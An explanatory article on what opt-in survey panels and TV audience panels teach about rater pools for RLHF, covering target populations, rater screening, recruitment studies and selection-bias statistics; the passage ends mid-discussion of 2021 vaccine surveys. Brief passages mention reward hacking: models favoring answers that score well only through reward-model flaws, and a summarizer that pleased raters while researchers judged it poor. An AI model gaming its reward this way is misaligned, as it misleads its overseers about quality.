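# Lessons from opt-in survey panels and audience ratings for the human feedback that trains AI

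## How survey panels, audience panels and AI rater pools work

AI developers pay people, called raters, to judge the answers that language models write, and then train the models on those judgments. A model's raters make up its rater pool. Some developers hire raters themselves. Others use crowdwork sites, where people pick up small paid tasks online, or vendors, which are companies that recruit and manage raters. In its September 2026 technical report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that workers on data work platforms help improve its models by selecting preferred answers, evaluating safety and testing the models adversarially.

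Pollsters and television ratings companies have run similar operations for decades, recruiting and paying people, checking the data they supply, and using a few thousand of them to represent a population of millions. Researchers have learned a good deal about how these panels go wrong. They can compare many of the panels' figures with an official count, such as an election result, but there is no official count of which AI answers people prefer.

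### Survey panels and audience panels

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being invited. The US polling organization Pew Research Center recruits its main survey panel this way. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, the panel has roughly 10,000 adults, and nobody can volunteer for it. Pew draws households at random from the US Postal Service's list of residential addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey, which ends with an invitation to join. Members then answer further surveys online or by telephone, for a small payment each time. In April 2021 Pew offered $5 to $20, depending on how hard a person's demographic group was to reach (Pew Research Center, 2021).

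Pew uses the panel to make estimates about the whole population, such as the share of adults who voted. But only the invitation is random. Pew knows the chance that it will select a given address, but not the chance that the person who lives there will join or keep answering. It therefore weights the data, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population.

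An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to answer surveys, usually for pay. Operators find members through online advertising, self-enrollment and email lists, according to *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026). Members can take as many surveys as they like and collect a small reward for each. Pew Research Center notes in an appendix to Mercer's report that this gives people a reason to finish as many as possible. A researcher may buy answers from one panel or from a marketplace that pools many, often with quotas for age, sex, race and education.

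Results from opt-in panels, like those from probability samples, are presented as percentages that describe a population. But the usual margin of sampling error assumes random selection. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes a warning from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, that reporting such a margin for an opt-in sample is misleading.

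In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults from three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government records and high-quality federal surveys. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 points for the opt-in samples, after identical weighting. But all three probability-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point. Pew attributes the overstatement to the panels having too many politically and civically engaged people, even though panelists were invited at random.

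An audience panel is a group of households or people whose viewing or listening a company meters to estimate program audiences. The main operator in the United States is Nielsen, which selects a county, then a group of blocks within it, then particular homes. Each home receives a $25 prepaid card at the start and further payments while it takes part, typically for up to three to five years. Nielsen does not accept volunteers, excludes anyone who works in the media, and forbids members from telling people outside the household that they belong. In Britain, Barb meters 7,000 homes with about 16,000 people (Barb 2024).

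The standard device is the people meter. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes it as an electronic meter that records what the television shows, plus a remote control that distinguishes each member of the household. The resulting rating is the percentage of a specific population that watched or listened, so it measures behavior rather than opinions about quality. Panel members do have to identify themselves, though, and the equipment has to work. Fortune (2022) reported that Nielsen had admitted that technical faults caused 9,400 of its 41,000 panel homes to misreport viewing between February 2020 and February 2021. By industry estimates, the error cost the broadcast networks billions of dollars in advertising.

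### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to give answers that people would probably prefer. Developers start with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and, usually, from example answers that people wrote. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single correct one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write one.

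RLHF begins with a prompt and two answers. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

Raters often record their choice on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly keep only which answer won, though the winner may just be the less wrong of two wrong answers. Vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a smaller contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

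The next step is to train a reward model, a model that learns from these comparisons to predict which answer raters would prefer. It assigns each answer a single number, its score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, and any two equal scores would give 50%, because only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert stresses.

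Nobody observes the scores directly, so the developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until it makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. The calculation treats every recorded choice as evidence about the quality of the answers, whether the rater thought carefully or clicked at random.

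Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most versions subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its starting point. Without this penalty, training can favor answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. A newer technique, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it needs the same kind of data.

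Some of this data comes from software rather than people. In mathematics, a program can often check which of two answers is correct, and developers also ask AI models to compare answers. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, but Anthropic's account confirms that paid raters are still part of the process.

### How rating resembles a survey, and how it differs

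*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of surveys and rating tasks. They observe that a rating task looks much like a web survey on the screen, because a person reads a prompt and picks from a fixed set of answers. The question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which of these responses is most helpful?). In both surveys and rating tasks, the researcher needs answers that accurately reflect what each person thinks, from people who together represent the judgments of the relevant population.

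Evidence from AI datasets suggests that researchers cannot assume that labels are accurate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The labels on those prompts therefore depended on which raters the researchers kept, though the reversal does not show which verdict was correct.

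Developers also face many of the same decisions as survey designers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists them: how many raters to use and how to select them, how to word the instructions, how to check the ratings, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. It also finds that existing projects make these decisions in very different ways, often without fully stating their reasons.

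Eckman and colleagues point out that survey respondents and raters do different work. Respondents answer many different questions and finish when the questions run out, while a rater judges a long series of similar items and often continues until he or she chooses to stop, so the amount each rater contributes can vary widely. Respondents mostly report their own opinions, behavior and circumstances, whereas raters mostly judge something outside themselves, such as an image or a product review. RLHF has elements of both, because a rater who says which answer is more helpful is judging a text and also expressing a personal preference.

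Survey panels and AI rater pools differ most in their purpose. A pollster who asks a sample of adults whether they have health insurance wants one figure, the share of the population that has it. An AI developer wants the model to learn a pattern from many judgments and apply it to prompts that no rater has seen. The share of people who prefer answer A to answer B on one particular prompt is of little use to the developer. Eckman and colleagues conclude that the population's views should be represented across the items as a whole, but that the raters of any single item need not mirror the population.

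Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for pollsters, say that each item usually gets about three raters, too few to represent any population. They add that "representative" means different things to survey researchers, who want rare groups in their true proportion, and machine learning researchers, who often want extra examples of them. They also note that crowdwork platforms are often opt-in and find their workers in much the same way as opt-in survey panels do.

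Whether an unrepresentative pool does harm depends largely on the task. If nearly everyone agrees that a photograph contains a bicycle, it hardly matters who looks at it. But people answer questions of taste or offense differently, so the result depends on who is in the pool.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score and has no term for who did the choosing, so the mix of raters can change which answer scores higher. Suppose 90% of older people and 30% of younger people prefer a formal answer to a chatty one. A pool with equal numbers of each would choose the formal answer 60% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those choices would score it about 0.4 higher than the chatty one. A pool with nine younger raters for every older one would choose the formal answer only 36% of the time, and the reward model would score it about 0.6 lower, even though nobody's opinion had changed.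 On a factual question that 95% of both groups answer correctly, the mix would make no difference to the scores.

Real tasks don't divide neatly into opinion and fact. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which raters' age and education affected whether they saw a comment on Wikipedia as an attack, as expected for a matter of opinion. But they also cite a study in which raters in the United States were more likely than raters in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image, which sounds like a purely factual question. They have good reason to suspect that RLHF is especially exposed to such differences, but they haven't measured this. In two studies they describe, including the one on Wikipedia comments, models trained on ratings from different demographic groups made different predictions, so differences between raters can carry over into the trained model.

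Survey and audience researchers have met the following failures often enough to study them closely:

- Self-selection: people decide for themselves whether to join or answer, which biases the results when that decision is related to what they would say.
- Nonresponse: some of the people who receive an invitation never answer, or leave the panel later, and those who remain may differ from them.
- Professional respondents: some people take surveys or rating tasks very often, mainly for money, and can come to supply much of the data.
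- Satisficing: a person gives an answer that is good enough to move on, without the effort of working out a view.
- Bogus answers: a person makes no attempt to answer truthfully and only wants the payment.
- Limits of weighting: weights can correct an imbalance only in characteristics that the researcher has measured.
- Tampering: someone with a stake in the result joins the panel or influences its members.

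## Deciding whose judgment to collect and choosing the raters

Before recruiting anyone, a survey researcher chooses the target population, the people the results should describe. AI developers face the same decision when they collect ratings. The ratings could represent the judgments of the model's users, everyone it affects, a country's adults, experts, or the developer itself. Each choice requires a different pool of raters and supports a different claim about the finished model.

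### Five possible target populations

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that helps doctors take clinical notes. The doctors are its users, but the notes also affect patients, families, insurers and hospital administrators, who may never use the model.

The case for asking users is that they know what they were trying to do. A doctor can tell whether a note will be useful at the next appointment, while a paid rater has to guess. Ratings from a good sample of users could show whether users prefer one version of the model to another, but not whether the preferred version is more accurate or better for anyone else. When a business builds a product on the model, it can also be unclear whether the user is the business or the people using its product. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022),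 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that such a business may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

People whom the model affects indirectly deserve to be consulted because they bear some of the consequences. For example, a patient might object to a note that the doctor finds convenient. But nobody has a list of these people, and almost anyone could be among them. Ziems and colleagues suggest considering who is most likely to be harmed and who has little say in the design. Ratings from these people support claims about a named group, such as the patients of certain clinics.

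A country's adults are easier to define, and a developer can at least check a sample's age, sex and education against a census. They suit questions about rules that apply to everyone, such as how a chatbot should discuss an election. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,000 demographically representative Americans to submit and rank priorities for making AI safe. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them, which is less than agreeing to adopt them. With sound recruitment, a sample like this supports statements about what American adults think. But most adults can't judge whether a clinical note leaves out a dangerous drug interaction.

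A developer needs experts to judge whether notes for patients meet a professional standard, but expert ratings can't show that patients find the notes clear. The developer also has to decide who counts as an expert, which is easy for drug interactions and hard for moral questions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tested a procedure for moral questions on a representative sample of 500 Americans. Values the researchers describe as "expert" ranked highest, although they had not named any experts in advance.

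Finally, a developer can treat its own judgment as the target and hire raters to apply it. OpenAI did this in an early project on summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. This approach supports only the narrow claim that the model does what its developer wanted, but the developer can check that claim directly.

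A developer can use several of these groups for one model, with pharmacists rating the dosages and patients rating the tone. It is a mistake to present one group's ratings as the preferences of another.

### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

The best-documented early rater pool is the one for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a vendor. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person rate each comparison. They kept the team small so they could work closely with the raters, and they answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room.

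Candidates for producing the training data first took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and the researchers measured how often these flags matched their own.
- They ranked model answers by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
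- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers used rough cutoffs of 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but made the final selection subjectively. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognize offense against many groups, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire people by demographic criteria, so the last question partly served the purpose of a survey's quotas.

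Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of the raters were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, that about three quarters were under 35, and that nearly nine in ten had a university degree. These figures come from a voluntary, anonymous survey that only 19 people answered, so 22% is four people. If the team had exactly 40 members, 21 did not answer, and the true share of Filipinos could have been anywhere from 10% (if none of the 21 was Filipino) to just over 60% (if all of them were). The share under 35 could have been between 35% and 88%. The true shares were probably far from these extremes, but the survey can't show what they were. In the earlier summarization project, 21 raters answered a similar optional survey, and 45% of them were American. OpenAI's pool may have changed a great deal between the two projects, or different kinds of people may have chosen to answer.

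Ouyang and colleagues screened the raters who produced their training data, and these raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate "held-out" group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, supplied no training data and agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The comparison gives no sign that screening made raters more consistent with each other, though it doesn't prove that screening was useless, because people weren't assigned to the two groups at random.

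The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. In another test, the researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the groups used for training, so the reward models had learned more than the tastes of particular individuals. But everyone in both tests came through the same hiring channels, so the results don't show whether other people would agree, just as comparing two halves of an opt-in panel doesn't show what people who never joined think.

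Other people's judgments shaped the model too. The researchers told raters in the instructions to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore choose different answers at the two stages without changing their mind. Most of the prompts for the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, who for most of the project were drawn from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They describe their result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and don't claim that this was the right group.

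### Screening raters for agreement

A pollster who dropped respondents for disagreeing with the research team would ruin the poll. Developers who screen raters for agreement do something similar because they want consistent ratings, but this screening can exclude careful people who have a different opinion.

Suppose a developer accepts only candidates who agree with the researchers on at least 75% of test comparisons. The researchers and 70% of candidates like gentle answers, while the other 30% of candidates like blunt ones. Tone decides one in five of the comparisons. On the rest, every candidate agrees with the researchers 90% of the time. On the comparisons about tone, candidates who like gentle answers also agree 90% of the time, but those who like blunt answers agree only 10% of the time. Their overall agreement is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, so the developer would reject them. The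 remaining pool would look nearly unanimous about tone, although 30% of the original candidates preferred blunt answers. A careless candidate could also score 74%, and the developer couldn't tell the two apart from the score alone.

Disagreement of this kind is common. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases, so raters genuinely disagreed on more than a fifth of all examples. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers, like survey researchers, define the target population and recruit raters by quota. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, add that a pool that includes people with clear and opposing views can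 produce a balanced model, even if those people aren't balanced individually.

Filtering raters may not help even a developer that only wants them to match its own judgment. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the lowest performers. But leaving out data from raters who agreed less often didn't improve the reward model. Collecting more opinions on each comparison looked more promising. When three raters judged the same pair, their most common choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

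One good reason to screen raters is that many of them aren't there to give their opinions. Survey organizations similarly employ trained coders who follow a codebook to sort open-ended answers into categories, and nobody expects the coders to represent the public. If a developer's rules forbid invented sources, a rater who prefers an answer with an invented source has made a mistake. OpenAI has published such rules in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier OpenAI project in which raters weren't closely supervised and had different ideas of quality from the researchers. The model learned to write summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor.

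This defense holds only for cases that the written rules cover. InstructGPT's raters had detailed instructions for the final evaluation, but in borderline cases they were supposed to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That is a matter of opinion, and the raters who produced the training data had been chosen partly because they shared the researchers' opinions. The researchers on the summarization project didn't have a complete written standard either. They agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. A developer could reduce the problem by testing candidates only on items that its rules clearly settle.

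### Attempts to recruit more widely

PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, was an early attempt to collect ratings from a broader group. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what a good answer was, because they wanted people's own views.

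For Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues used samples matched to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. Even with the matching, these were opt-in samples. They note that their participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

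The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this may be due to chance or to differences in topic, since samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings and the models' positions also changed with the type of conversation.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US data, groups of men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population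 as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for people who were not white. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four. Better recruitment therefore can't produce one model that everybody likes best, though it can show a developer how opinions differ.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which participants did not review themselves. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around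 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI had previously trained the AI ranker on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how the ranker applied the document. Some of the agreement between the ranker and participants may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI also acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias.

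The participants influenced the changes, but OpenAI's staff decided which ones to make. The staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, weighed them against safety policy and practical constraints, and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

Participants had also rated and written criteria for a good answer to each prompt. OpenAI researchers later used these to build a dataset, published in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, and the short version has at most four. To make the short version, the researchers used language models and human review to merge similar criteria and select highly rated ones that didn't conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version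 was to avoid unrequested moral or religious commentary, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. Participants on average rated both positively, but the short version includes neither, which shows that a developer who recruits widely can still lose the disagreement at a later step.

To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank new answers. Individual participants preferred the answer favored by the criteria a little over 60% of the time, with similar results in both groups. The researchers caution that recruitment channels and opt-in selection prevent strong claims about how people in general would respond.

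### Expert contractors and AI raters

By 2026, vendors were recruiting many professionals to write and judge training data. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that the vendor Mercor and similar companies place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) gives Mercor's own figure of about 30,000 professionals a week and names OpenAI and Anthropic as past or present customers.

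The feature attributes the change to the limits of ordinary ratings. Chatbots trained on them became good at sounding intelligent but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write detailed lists of what good work must contain. An answer can then be scored on the items it satisfies. In the short version of CoVal, for instance, an answer that meets two of four criteria scores 0.5.

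Professional raters sometimes work outside their expertise. The feature follows Katya, a pseudonym for a former journalist and marketing writer who joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and criteria for a customer they knew only as "the client". After the client's project ended abruptly, she took another job through Mercor, judging whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English. Although Katya could judge the English, those learners were better placed than she was to say whether the tone suited them.

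The experts are not a random sample of their professions either. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. This hardly matters for checking whether a legal citation exists, but it could matter for judging when a client should settle a case, because lawyers with time for rating work may have had different careers from lawyers with full practices.

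AI models can both compare answers and write the criteria for judging them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a paper from Scale AI, describes a method that adds criteria during training. A language model examines a pair of answers, one from the model in training and one from a comparison model, and proposes new criteria. The training program removes duplicates and combines the rest with the existing list, which people or another AI model may have written. The combined list then determines the reward, and nobody needs to look at the new answers.

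AI raters are best suited to applying a developer's written standard, because they can do so quickly and on a very large scale, though OpenAI warns that the results can change with the model that interprets the rules. They are a poor substitute for a sample of users or citizens, because a thousand judgments from one model don't represent the opinions of a thousand people. Xu and colleagues note that developers often make AI judges name a single winner even when people's preferences differ. A developer who wants to know how patients or voters would judge an answer still has to ask some of them, if only to check the AI rater against their replies. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM for this purpose.

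## Measuring who volunteers and who does not answer

A developer can decide exactly whose judgment it wants and still end up with the wrong raters, because the people it invites choose whether to take part. Survey statisticians have a short formula for the resulting error, which implies that a pool can be accurate even if almost everyone refuses to join, as long as those who refuse would have given the same answers as those who join.

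### The selection bias formula

Suppose each person in the target population has some chance p of joining a rater pool. Each person also has an answer y, which is 1 if they prefer answer X and 0 if they don't. The average of y across the population is the true share who prefer X. But people with a high p are more likely to be in the pool, so the pool's average counts each person in proportion to p. In a large pool that average is close to mean(p × y) / mean(p). The bias is the difference between this and the truth:

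bias = mean(p × y) / mean(p) − mean(y)

Putting both terms over mean(p) gives:

bias = [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p) = cov(p, y) / mean(p)

The part in square brackets is the covariance of p and y. It is positive if people who prefer X are more likely to join, negative if they are less likely, and zero if joining is unrelated to preferring X.

A hypothetical population of one million people has two equal halves. In the first half, 2% of people join the pool and 70% prefer X. In the second, 0.5% join and 40% prefer X. Within each half, joining is unrelated to preference. The true share who prefer X is 55%, the average of 70% and 40%. The pool contains 10,000 people from the first half, of whom 7,000 prefer X, and 2,500 from the second, of whom 1,000 prefer X. The share of the pool who prefer X is therefore 8,000 out of 12,500, or 64%, which is 9 points too high.

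The formula gives the same result. The average chance of joining is 1.25%, and each half is 0.75 percentage points away from it. Each half's preference for X is 15 points away from the average of 55%. The half that joins more also likes X more, so the covariance is 0.0075 × 0.15 = 0.001125. Dividing that by the average chance of joining, 0.0125, gives 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't help. If both halves joined at ten times their current rates, the pool would have 125,000 members and 64% of them would still prefer X. If both halves joined at the same rate of 0.5%, the pool would be accurate, apart from chance, even though 99.5% of the population had stayed out. The usual margin of error wouldn't reveal the problem either, because for a random sample of 12,500 it would be about 0.8 points, less than a tenth of the actual error.

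A reward model trained on this pool would nearly triple X's lead over the other answer, from 0.20 to 0.58. In this example, a developer who knew which half each rater came from could correct the lead by weighting the ratings.

Eckman and colleagues use a diagram to show that bias arises when a characteristic of raters affects both how likely they are to do a rating task and how likely they are to give a particular rating. In one of their examples, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more likely to accept a job labeling photos of possible bike lane violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others don't.

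Eckman and colleagues cite research showing that workers on MTurk, Amazon's crowdwork site, were younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. They also cite a study in which conservative raters were less likely to flag anti-Black language, and the finding that age affects whether people see a Wikipedia comment as an attack. Since age is related both to who works on MTurk and to how people judge these comments, there is good reason to expect some bias when MTurk workers judge personal attacks, but these studies don't show how large it is. Eckman and colleagues suspect that such effects are more common than the literature suggests, because many projects never record who their raters are.

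Breaking either link would remove the bias. A developer could recruit people with more varied motives, though Eckman and colleagues doubt this will help much, since many people have no interest in labeling data for AI. Another option is to train raters to judge more uniformly, which suits a developer that only wants them to apply its written rules.

### How a large pool can be less accurate than a small sample

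Nobody can observe a person's chance of joining. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces it with a record of what happened, R, which is 1 for everyone who took part and 0 for everyone else. The error in the sample average is then exactly:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, ρ (rho) is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much they vary. For a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, σ is 0.5. The identity comes from the same covariance formula with R in place of p. The mean of R is f, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and the covariance of R and the answer is ρ multiplied by their standard deviations. Dividing that covariance by f gives the identity.

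Suppose 250,000 people out of 200 million answer a question on which the population is evenly split, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.00125, (1 − f) / f is 799, which has a square root of 28.3, and the error is 0.005 × 28.3 × 0.5 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. This error comes from a correlation that most people would consider negligible. A correlation of 0.005 here means that about 14 in every 10,000 people who prefer X took part, compared with about 11 in every 10,000 of the rest.

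Meng also calculates the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data collected. It is approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), or 50 in this example. A random sample of 50 people would also typically be wrong by about 7 points, but a careful researcher would report a wide margin of error with it. The usual calculation for 250,000 people gives a margin of 0.2 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

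Meng compared a large US election survey from 2016 with the official result and found a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in the survey and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, the answers of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400.

Meng could calculate ρ only because the election result provided the true value. A sample includes only people who took part, so it can't directly show how they differ from everyone else. An AI developer has no such benchmark, but it could borrow values of ρ from surveys that have one and check whether errors of that size would change which answer wins. Meng suggests this kind of sensitivity check for future election polls.

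Borrowed values of ρ need care because ρ isn't a fixed property of a recruitment method. In the example with two halves, ρ is about 0.020. If both halves joined at twice the rate, the bias would still be 9 points, but ρ would rise to about 0.029. The effective sample size would stay at about 31 people, no matter how many raters the developer added.

### The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, correctly predicted the five presidential elections from 1916 to 1932, according to the website History Matters. In 1936 it mailed out about 10 million ballots and received nearly 2.4 million back. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 42.9% favored the president, Franklin Roosevelt, and the rest favored the Republican, Alf Landon. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the two-party vote, so the poll was off by 19.6 points, which is about the typical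 error of a random sample of six voters.

Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, argues that the usual explanation for the magazine's wrong forecast is mistaken. According to that explanation, the magazine took most of its addresses from telephone directories and lists of car owners, so it reached mainly well-off people, who voted Republican. George Gallup, whose own polling company had predicted the winner, promoted this account for decades.

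Lusinchi's main evidence is a Gallup poll from May 1937. At the request of a student named Don Cahalan, Gallup's interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it back. After weighting, 53.9% of people who owned a car or a telephone had voted for Roosevelt. Among those who had received a ballot, 56.6% favored him, so the *Digest* would have named the right winner if all of them had replied.

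But nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned the ballot, compared with fewer than a fifth of Roosevelt's. With these return rates, the selection bias formula gives an error of 13.7 points, and the list accounts for the other 5.9. Lusinchi thinks many people used the ballot to protest against Roosevelt's New Deal.

An earlier analysis of the same poll divided the blame differently. In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire roughly estimated that the list accounted for 11 points and nonresponse for 7. He used unweighted data, in which Roosevelt voters and telephone owners were overrepresented. Lusinchi corrected for this, but had to make rough assumptions. Only 764 people in the poll remembered receiving a ballot, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true figure was 24%. Lusinchi had no independent figures for how nonrespondents voted, so he adjusted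 their answers by the same factors as the respondents'. He accepts that the result isn't definitive.

Two other pieces of evidence support Lusinchi's view that nonresponse caused more of the error. Cahalan interviewed a random sample of 693 people in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from the part of the *Digest*'s list that came from the telephone book. Their votes had split almost evenly between the candidates, as the city's had, but Landon's supporters were twice as likely as Roosevelt's to have returned the ballot. The magazine's editors also reported mailing ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters in three cities and getting the same results as elsewhere.

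A balanced invitation list therefore doesn't guarantee an AI developer a balanced pool, and neither does a method's past success. The *Digest*'s method had worked in five elections, and the magazine couldn't have known beforehand that it would fail in the sixth.

### The US vaccine surveys of 2021

In early 2021 several surveys asked Americans whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later published the actual numbers. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the survey results with the CDC's numbers in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. The largest survey, by Facebook and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 in each round.

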